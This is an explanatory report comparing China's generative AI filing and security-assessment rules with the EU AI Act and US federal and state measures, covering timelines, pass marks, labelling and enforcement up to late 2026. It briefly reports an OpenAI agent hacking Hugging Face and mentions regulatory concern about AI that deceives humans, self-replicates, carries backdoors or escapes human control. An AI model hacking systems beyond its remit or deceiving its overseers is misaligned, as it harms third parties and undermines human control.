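# China's generative AI filing rules compared with the EU AI Act and US approaches

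## The three sets of rules and which came first

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. China has regulated generative AI services since 15 August 2023 under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures). A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The European Union (EU) and the United States have regulated AI by other means over the same years. Both China and the EU are reputed to have regulated AI first.

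### The three systems

China regulates AI through a series of regulations, each covering one application of the technology, rather than through a general statute. The CAC drafted the main ones. The first covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a news feed or a shopping app shows next. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes its requirements: users must be able to switch recommendations off, platforms must be able to intervene manually in lists of trending topics, and companies must protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. It also created an algorithm registry, where companies file basic information about algorithms that can affect public opinion. The second regulation covers "deep synthesis", the regulators' name for using deep learning to generate or alter media, and requires a watermark on the output.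 The third, the Interim Measures, reuses the registry by requiring providers to follow the filing procedure (bei'an) of the recommendation rules.

The EU has one statute, the AI Act, which covers AI in general and grades its duties by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four risk levels. At the top are nine banned practices, among them social scoring and scraping facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk systems, which are used in sensitive areas listed in the Act, such as hiring or exam scoring, carry heavy duties, but a July 2026 amendment postponed these until December 2027 at the earliest. Chatbot providers must tell users they are talking to a machine, and most other software carries no duties. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. The most capable of these are classed as a "systemic risk" and carry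 extra safety duties. The AI Office, a body inside the Commission, supervises them.

The US Congress had passed no federal AI law as of October 2026, according to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), an AFP overview. Federal policy rests on promises from companies and on executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies that the next president can withdraw. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Voluntary measures have replaced it. A June 2026 order covers early government access to the strongest models, and in a September 2026 accord company heads pledged independent audits, with no penalty for falling short. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, tests models under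 agreements with their developers. Binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026). Colorado enacted AI rules and then cut them back, according to Chee's *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (2026). Trump has pushed to block state AI laws, but Congress has repeatedly refused.

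### First at what?

On its page about the Act, the Commission calls it both "the first-ever legal framework on AI" and the first-ever *comprehensive* one. The second claim is narrower. Sheehan, by contrast, holds that China introduced the first "detailed, binding regulations" for common uses of AI in 2021 and 2022. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang goes further. She credits China with the first comprehensive regulation of recommendation algorithms, the first curbs on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people), the first proposal for comprehensive rules on generative AI, and the first licensing requirement for launching generative AI services.

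The dates partly establish which of the three sets of rules came first. The EU dates after the proposal stage come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| August 2021 | The CAC publishes its draft rules on recommendation algorithms |
| 1 March 2022 | China's recommendation rules take effect |
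| 25 November 2022 | Chinese regulators sign the deep synthesis rules |
| 10 January 2023 | The deep synthesis rules take effect |
| 11 April 2023 | The CAC publishes its draft measures on generative AI |
| 10 July 2023 | Seven Chinese agencies issue the final Interim Measures |
| 15 August 2023 | The Interim Measures take effect |
| October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
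| January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the AI Act begins |

The EU was the first of the two to put a proposal on the table, by four months. China then overtook it. The recommendation rules went from draft to force in about six months and the Interim Measures in about four, whereas the AI Act needed more than three years. Some of that gap reflects the kind of instrument. The Chinese texts are regulations that ministries and agencies issue under existing laws, while the AI Act is legislation that had to pass the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Set statute against statute and the EU is ahead, because China still has none. So the Commission's longer claim is defensible. The short one is not: detailed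 Chinese rules on AI had been in force for more than two years when the Act arrived. (A defender of the short version might point out that the recommendation regulation never uses the term "artificial intelligence", which is true, as Sheehan notes, but the algorithms it regulates are machine learning.)

China was also first with binding rules aimed at generative AI, although writers disagree about which rules those were. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, say they were the Interim Measures. But the earlier deep synthesis rules already covered the generation of text, images, audio and video. In April 2023, while the Interim Measures were only a draft, Arnold & Porter told clients in *What to Know About China's New AI Regulations* (2023) that the deep synthesis provisions "govern generative AI", and Sheehan also equates deep synthesis with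 generative AI. On that reading, China had signed a generative AI regulation a few days before ChatGPT came out. This was partly luck, since Sheehan traces the rules to alarm over face-swap videos, and the CAC wrote rules with chatbots in mind only in response to ChatGPT. Under either text, China's duties applied about two years or more before the EU's duties for general-purpose models.

Executive Order 14110, which lasted less than fifteen months, came between the Chinese and EU rules, and accounts of a race between Beijing and Brussels tend to leave it out. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public, regardless of how powerful the underlying model is. The American order singled out the most powerful systems, nearly two years before the EU's systemic risk duties applied.

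The order of enforcement is harder to establish. Sun and Zeng report that within three weeks of the Interim Measures taking effect, eleven companies had completed filings and "received approval" to offer their services, though some may not have been required to file. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. If only the new AI rules count, China was first by about three years.

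Authorities acted before the new rules were in place. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, relying on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that has applied since 2018. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. This was enforcement against a generative AI service, and it came before even the Chinese draft. But it does not make the EU first with AI law, since the order would have been much the same for any company that handled personal data in that way. If action under older law counts, China was still earlier. By February 2023, Zhang recounts, Chinese authorities had barred the tech companies Tencent and Ant Group from building ChatGPT into their platforms. In April 2018 the news app Toutiao had temporarily disappeared from Chinese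 app stores over inappropriate content, which its owner, ByteDance, blamed on its recommendation algorithm. The Italian case is better documented, because the authority published its order, while Zhang relies on a press report for the instruction to Tencent and Ant.

### Labelling

Rules on labelling AI output are easier to compare because China and the EU have similar requirements for a notice that people can see and a hidden mark that software can detect.

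The CAC released its labelling measures and a mandatory national standard on 14 March 2025. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) gives the measures' starting date as 1 September 2025. They require an explicit label for the user and an implicit one in the file's metadata. Platforms must also check, disclose and preserve the labels, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The developer Zhipu AI, for example, complied by putting an "AI-generated" notice in its Qingyan chatbot and adding a disclaimer to any text users copied from it, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

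The EU's equivalent, Article 50 of the AI Act, began to apply on 2 August 2026, eleven months later. Chatbots must identify themselves as AI, deepfakes need a label, and generated content needs a machine-readable mark. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a code of practice on how to do this. Providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026), so the gap for those products is fifteen months. The United States has no federal AI statute that could impose a similar duty.

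In one sense, China's lead is longer than eleven months. The deep synthesis rules had required watermarks since January 2023, the Interim Measures repeated the duty for images and video, and the 2025 measures put those existing duties into effect. But the original duty may have achieved little before 2025 if it needed a technical standard and a second set of rules that year. Penalties appear later still. Mills reports that the CAC sanctioned apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI over labelling in 2026.

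### What China dropped from its draft

The regulation that gave China its lead is milder than the first draft. Ye (2023), in *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services*, reported for Reuters on 11 April 2023 that the CAC wanted companies to submit security assessments before launching products to the public. Much had changed three months later, and commentators stress the change in scope most.

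The draft applied to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as the provision of services to the public (*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). The final Article 2 covers only services to the public in mainland China and expressly excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, English text from AGORA, 2023). *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (The China Project, 2023) calls the words "to the public" an important addition.

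The draft also mentioned the public, and its Chinese wording has no "and" between developing or using generative AI and serving the public. It can therefore be read as covering only those who develop or use generative AI *in order to* serve the public, in which case it never covered pure research. Lawyers were unsure at the time. Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* asked whether the draft would cover a service licensed to a single Chinese company for in-house use. The final text resolved the doubt in the industry's favour, which is a smaller concession than removing a clear ban or duty. Other rules can still apply to in-house tools. Sun and Zeng point out that those on deep synthesis and recommendation algorithms apply whether or not the users are members of "the public".

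The other changes are easier to establish, because the two texts can stand side by side.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Every provider, before serving the public | Only providers whose services have "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more so |
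| Illegal output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | Providers must stop it promptly, correct the model and report it, with no deadline for the correction |
| Users' real names | Providers must require them | No provision |
| Profiling of users from what they type | Banned | No provision |
| Serious breaches | Suspension or termination, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension |

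Some of these deletions matter less than they seem to. The draft's real-name rule was based on the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force. The final version dropped the fines, but Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) notes that regulators can still impose financial penalties under other legislation. The assessment requirement appears looser in the final version, since the draft required an assessment from every provider serving the public and the final version requires one only from some. Slaughter and May, however, described it as a tightening.

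Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to feedback from industry, including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and to research institutes close to the industry ministry. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other agencies joined it in issuing the final text, including the planning commission and the science ministry, whose job is to promote the technology. New articles encourage innovation in algorithms and chips and the sharing of computing power. The final text also added a stricter provision, Article 20, which lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. In Zhang's view, the final Measures offer the Chinese public little protection and serve mainly to signal to companies that the state wants the industry to grow.

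### Influence abroad

In July 2023 it seemed plausible that China's early start would give it influence abroad. Sheehan, in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, predicted that the rules would spread as "the default settings for Chinese technology exports", shaping the content controls on language models in Indonesia, for instance. Slaughter and May thought that China might use its "first mover advantage" to set a minimum standard for generative AI regulation elsewhere. Sheehan's forecast at least describes a mechanism that doesn't depend on foreign governments admiring the Chinese rules, since a model trained to pass a Chinese assessment may well behave in some of the same ways overseas.

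The best candidate for Chinese influence on EU rules is recent. China's regulations on AI companions, which aim to curb emotional dependency, took effect in July 2026. eNCA reports that in September the EU proposed that chatbots must not simulate relationships "in ways that create emotional dependency". The timing and similar language could mean that the EU borrowed from China, but they fit equally well with both responding to the same problem. eNCA links the European proposal to a spate of suicides following children's conversations with chatbots, with no mention of China.

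The timing of the labelling rules is evidence against Chinese influence on the EU. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already contained a duty to disclose deepfakes, nine months before the CAC published its draft on deep synthesis. Ideas have also reached China from abroad. Sheehan shows that Chinese academics, companies and state media studied New York City's algorithmic transparency requirements and an American news site's deepfake video while China was developing its first two regulations, and regards this as a strength of Chinese regulators. Slaughter and May saw the final Interim Measures, which promised graded management by category, as a possible step towards the EU's risk-based method.

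EU technology law is supposed to spread because foreign companies want access to the EU market enough to change their products for it. OpenAI reportedly blocked users in mainland China in 2023 to stay outside Chinese law, which is another reason to doubt that the Interim Measures spread in the same way.

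## What is covered and what must be shown before release

Under the Chinese rules, coverage depends first on the service, while the EU and the American states mostly start with the model and how much computation was used to train it.

### What triggers the rules

Under China's public-opinion test, a public service must file if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". CAC provisions from 2018 explain the phrase with a list (forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and so on) and a catch-all for anything that gives the public a channel for expression or could move people to act together. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time does not obviously fit this description. Companies launching general chatbots in China tend to file anyway, which is prudent because the test has no numerical threshold and the regulator decides what the words mean.

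Under the EU AI Act, coverage depends on training compute for general-purpose AI models and on use, regardless of compute, for high-risk systems. Commission guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is only indicative, and a model above it that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, though the developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

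The US federal criteria for coverage are secret. Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's published criteria. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework officials showed to companies covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term, and that it excludes open models. The definition was still unclear in September, when a source said it amounted to "you know what I mean", according to a second Axios *Scoop*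 (2026).

The two main US state laws use published numerical thresholds to define what they cover. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill based coverage on how much a developer had spent on training compute, but the amendments Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated when she signed it in December 2025 brought it close to California's thresholds.

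A developer can work out before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold. But compute is a crude measure of danger, and it gets cruder as developers learn to do more with less of it. The American benchmark at least measures what the government is worried about, but outsiders can't check who falls under it. China's trigger depends on how many people a service might influence, so it covers a weak public chatbot but misses a very powerful model that a company keeps for its own staff, whereas SB 53 covers the powerful model and misses the chatbot.

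### The Chinese security assessment

The Interim Measures require a security assessment but do not explain how to do one. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the method in February 2024 in technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The document requires providers to submit their assessment results when they file. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, ties it to the assessment duty in Article 17 of the Measures.

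Before collecting training data from any source, such as a website or a ready-made dataset, the provider must sample it and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks the data again after collection. It also needs open-source licences, collection records, purchase contracts or user authorisations to show where the data came from. It then tests samples from the full set of training data. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96% must be acceptable, and software checks at least a tenth of the data against a pass mark of 98%.

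Content is "acceptable" if it is free of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting the overthrow of the socialist system and harming the country's image, as well as terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals such as breaches of privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information.

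The provider must also test the model's answers. It builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums leave the provider to decide where 870 of the 2,000 go. It then draws at least 1,000 questions for each of three checks, one by people, one by keyword search and one by a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories). At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable in each check. The 10% allowance is less lenient than it sounds, because the questions target the listed risks and the score applies to the model's raw output, before the company filters it.

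A separate test covers refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of at least 300 questions that it ought to refuse. A chatbot could pass this test by refusing everything to do with politics, so TC260 also requires a second bank of questions that the model should answer. These cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300. The model therefore has to give acceptable answers to questions about Chinese politics.

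The provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. Whoever does it marks each provision of the document as met, not met or not applicable, with evidence. A report with unmet provisions doesn't automatically fail, since the provider can argue that another measure achieves the same effect or set out a plan for meeting them. If the provider did the assessment in-house, the company's legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person in charge of its legality must sign the report. One person can sign in two of these roles.

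The numbers make the test look more precise than it is. The company writes the questions and grades the answers, and lenient questions would raise its score.

### The 2025 national standard

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which builds on TC260-003, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) describes its purpose as supporting filing, registration and testing, which gives companies a strong reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

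The main figures are the same as in the 2024 document: 2,000 questions, 90% acceptable answers, 95% and 5% for refusals, and 96% and 98% for training data. But their legal status has changed. The 90% mark and the 5% limit on bad sources are in the main text, while the size of the question bank and the other pass marks, which were requirements in 2024, are now in an appendix of reference methods.

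Several tests became broader. The question banks must now cover every language the service supports and every kind of output. The sample of 4,000 training items applies separately to text, images, audio and video. Providers must also regularly check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and keep records of a new assessment after each important update. However, the keyword and classifier checks on answers are now a single check, and providers no longer have to assess the chip supply chain.

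More importantly, the requirements in the 2025 standard contain nothing equivalent to TC260-003's passage on extreme risks. That passage urged providers to watch for AI that could deceive humans, replicate itself, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons, though it did not require them to test for these risks. In a note on the Standardization Administration of China's text, translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also doubt whether anyone can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely and updating their models so fast.

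### Filing and registration

Only filing requires the full assessment. An app that only calls an already filed model can go through registration instead, a lighter procedure at the CAC's local office. English-language accounts often call both procedures "registration", which makes it hard to tell how much a given company had to prove.

TC260-003 allowed a provider to build on a third party's foundation model only if that model had been filed, which shut out American models that nobody had filed in China. The 2025 standard's requirements no longer contain that clause, but the registration shortcut still requires a filed model, so the practical effect for small developers is much the same. A company that fine-tunes a filed model on its own data has changed the model that was originally assessed, and should probably expect to file.

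### What the EU asks for

The developer of a general-purpose model has four basic duties under the AI Act. It must keep technical documentation on matters such as the model's design, training and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also supply information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data using the Commission's template. Developers that release a model, including its weights, under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

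China and the EU are closest in how they treat training data, and differ mostly in who can see the documentation. A Chinese provider's sampling records go into an assessment for the regulator. The EU's training data summary is public so that authors and publishers can look for signs that a developer used their work. The Act sets no maximum share of bad content.

The EU AI Act places further duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. Those that sign must produce two main documents, a framework setting out how the company will judge and handle risk and a safety and security report on the model explaining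 why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company sends the report to the AI Office around the time of release. The code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

China sets fixed pass marks and mostly tests what a model will say, while the EU's code covers what a model could help someone do, or do by itself, and leaves each company to propose its own limits. Anyone can calculate how far a company fell short of the Chinese pass marks. Whether a European safety report is good enough is a matter of judgement, so the AI Office needs staff who can argue with the developer's experts.

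Conformity assessment is a different procedure, which applies to high-risk systems. It is not Europe's equivalent of the Chinese filing, because no one in the EU uses it to approve the language model underlying a chatbot. The provider checks that its system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, the provider does this alone. Outside bodies are involved for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed an outside check.

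### What US developers hand over and publish

At the federal level developers hand over the model itself. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*; NIST is the standards agency that houses the centre. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may provide versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, and testing can continue after launch. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these did not provide for public transparency about the testing. (By November 2026 the centre had apparently changed its name: PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)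 calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

Testing a model without its safeguards may reveal more about dangerous capabilities than any questionnaire, but developers take part voluntarily. The September accord, under which six companies have now agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, is also voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

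The state laws mainly require publication. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that covers intended uses, summarises the risk assessments and discloses how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can redact trade secrets. Smaller developers above the compute threshold publish a shorter report. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same.

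Incident reporting rules in the US are uneven. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and New York will allow 72 hours. After an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Axios found that the federal framework has no process for public incident reports and that the state laws don't cover the hack either.

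### One chatbot in three places

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and releases its weights, the learned numbers that make it run, under a free licence. A second company lightly fine-tunes the model and uses it to offer a public chatbot in China, the EU and California.

In China, the chatbot company is responsible for nearly all the work. It must test the training data, the model's answers and its refusals, then file the service, unless the local office accepts registration instead because the developer has already filed the model. The company may struggle to get the training records if the developer is abroad or uncooperative. The developer probably has no obligations for releasing weights, since TC260 defines a provider as someone offering a service through an interface.

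In the EU, the model's training compute is well above the threshold for general-purpose models and 30% of the threshold for systemic risk. Its developer needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The chatbot company must mark generated content and tell users that they are talking to a machine. It takes on a model developer's duties only if its fine-tuning uses a large amount of compute. The Commission's guidelines set the indicative threshold at a third of the original training compute, which is 10²⁴ operations for this model.

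In the United States, the model has used 3% of the computation that would bring it under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and the federal framework excludes open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could volunteer a model. California's AB 2013, which has no compute threshold, does apply. Since January 2026, it has required developers of public generative AI, and companies that substantially modify it, to post a summary of the training data.

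Two changes to the example pull the systems further apart.

| | The model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The chatbot screens job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| China | No change | Filing still applies if the public can use it. If employers use it only in-house, the Interim Measures do not apply, but privacy law requires an impact assessment for automated decisions |
| EU | The developer must notify the Commission, loses the open-source exemption and takes on the systemic-risk duties | The chatbot company must complete a conformity assessment once the postponed high-risk rules apply |
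| US | No change: the model is still below 10²⁶ operations, and still open | Employment and discrimination laws apply. New York City, for example, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools |

A tenfold increase in computation affects the requirements only in Europe. Job screening is harder to classify because the chatbot company may not have intended that use. If an employer uses a general chatbot to rank applicants, the AI Act can treat the employer as the provider of a high-risk system, which makes the employer responsible for the conformity assessment.

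## Who can stop a release and what follows a breach

A licence is permission that an authority must give before release and may refuse. In early December 2026, none of the three systems formally required one for a general chatbot. In practice, Chinese companies wait for the CAC's answer before launching, and in June 2026 two American developers found that the US government could keep a model from the public.

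### The path of a Chinese filing

A provider applies to its provincial internet office with its security assessment, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and bank of test questions. The provincial office checks the documents, tests the model with its own questions and passes the application to the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). If the CAC is also satisfied, it issues a number and adds the service to a public list. Services already live must display the model's name and number prominently or on their product page, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), a notice of 20 November.

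Lawyers distinguish this filing from a licence because Chinese law does. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, national statutes, State Council regulations and some local legislation can create licences, but ministries cannot create them in their own rules, such as the Interim Measures. The filing procedure, which comes from the recommendation rules, is also mild as written. A company can file up to ten working days *after* its service starts, and the authority then has 30 working days to issue a number if the documents are complete. No provision in that procedure lets an official reject a company because its chatbot gives bad answers.

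The practice is stricter, because the assessment comes first and companies treat the filing number as a condition of launching. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in July 2024 that its model had failed the first time, for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the whole process took months. If officials can send a model back and keep the company off the market until they are satisfied, they are withholding consent, which is why Zhang calls the requirement a licence. On the practical test she is right, at least for services that fall under the public-opinion test. The legal label still matters to a company whose application fails, because the licensing law entitles a rejected applicant to written reasons and a route of appeal, while an applicant for a filing may get neither.

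Filings have grown quickly. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports the figures up to July 2025, and the later ones come from the CAC's announcements.

| Date | Services filed, running total |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| July 2025 | More than 490 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 |

That is about 20 new filings a month in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 50 in the first ten months of 2026. Local offices had also registered 955 applications that call a filed model. The totals count only successes, so they do not show how many companies applied, how many the CAC refused, how many gave up or how long the rest waited. The faster pace could mean that officials have become more lenient, or just that more companies are applying.

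### Chinese penalties and the app stores

A breach of the Interim Measures can lead to penalties under other statutes. The heaviest is in the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for the most serious failures to deal with banned content. If no other statute applies, the authorities can warn the company, criticise it publicly, order it to fix the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

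The penalties in known cases are much milder than those maximums. In 2024 a district internet office in Chongqing warned a company that had offered ChatGPT through its website without an assessment, and ordered it to stop. In June 2025 the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps and mini-programs. It also sanctioned apps over labelling in 2026. These cases suggest that developers who skip the filing usually lose the product, which is serious for a small developer.

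App stores do some of the regulator's work, so an unfiled app may never reach iPhone users even if no official finds it. Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the Interim Measures took effect. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Apple added a compliance page for apps in mainland China that generate content or include features subject to a security assessment. Developers must provide the information when they submit new apps, and by 31 January 2027 for existing ones. Those that use someone else's model may also have to upload the agreement that permits it.

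### The EU acts after release

A developer can release a general-purpose model in the EU without prior approval. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must notify the Commission but need not wait for a reply. The AI Office's powers begin once the model is on the market. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate models itself, and require developers to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers to a request for information.

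The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. He reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects the paperwork to be ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

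By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. In the same month several campaign groups, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, which the EU has little capacity to check.

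Recall is also impossible in practice once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, although a company that runs its model on its own servers can switch off European access within hours.

The AI Act's closest equivalent to prior consent is the conformity assessment for high-risk systems, particularly where an outside body must issue a certificate and can refuse. The assessment is not yet in operation. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start, and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that many of the technical standards and guidelines companies need are still unfinished.

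The same regulation tightened other parts of the Act by banning AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Banned practices carry the Act's highest fines, up to 7% of turnover or €35 million. The regulation also extended the AI Office's supervision to AI inside very large online platforms and to some systems that model developers build on their own models.

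### The United States in the summer of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, telling agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, recounts that the White House cancelled a planned signing ceremony hours before it began, after technology leaders objected, and that the 30-day version followed twelve days later. Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

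Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos had alarmed officials since April because it could find and exploit software flaws. Export controls normally restrict what leaves the country, but these also cut off the American public. One likely reason is that US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and an online service can't easily tell who its users are.

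The controls lasted 18 days. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted them on 30 June after a national security review. According to Webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5. The word "approve" is awkward because the administration had disclaimed preclearance four weeks earlier.

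On 26 June, while the controls were still in place, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to start that way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The framework was due by 1 August. The White House invited companies to review it at the start of that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not establish, including whether companies may also share models with foreign governments. Public information about testing has also shrunk. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing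 its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect.

### Is this licensing?

Conner also made the fullest case for calling the American system a licence, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress. The think tank regularly criticises Trump, but the argument doesn't depend on its politics. In June and July the government decided what standard a model had to meet, who could have it early and when everyone else could. OpenAI agreed to its limited preview two weeks after the government took a competitor's models off the market, so its consent is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse.

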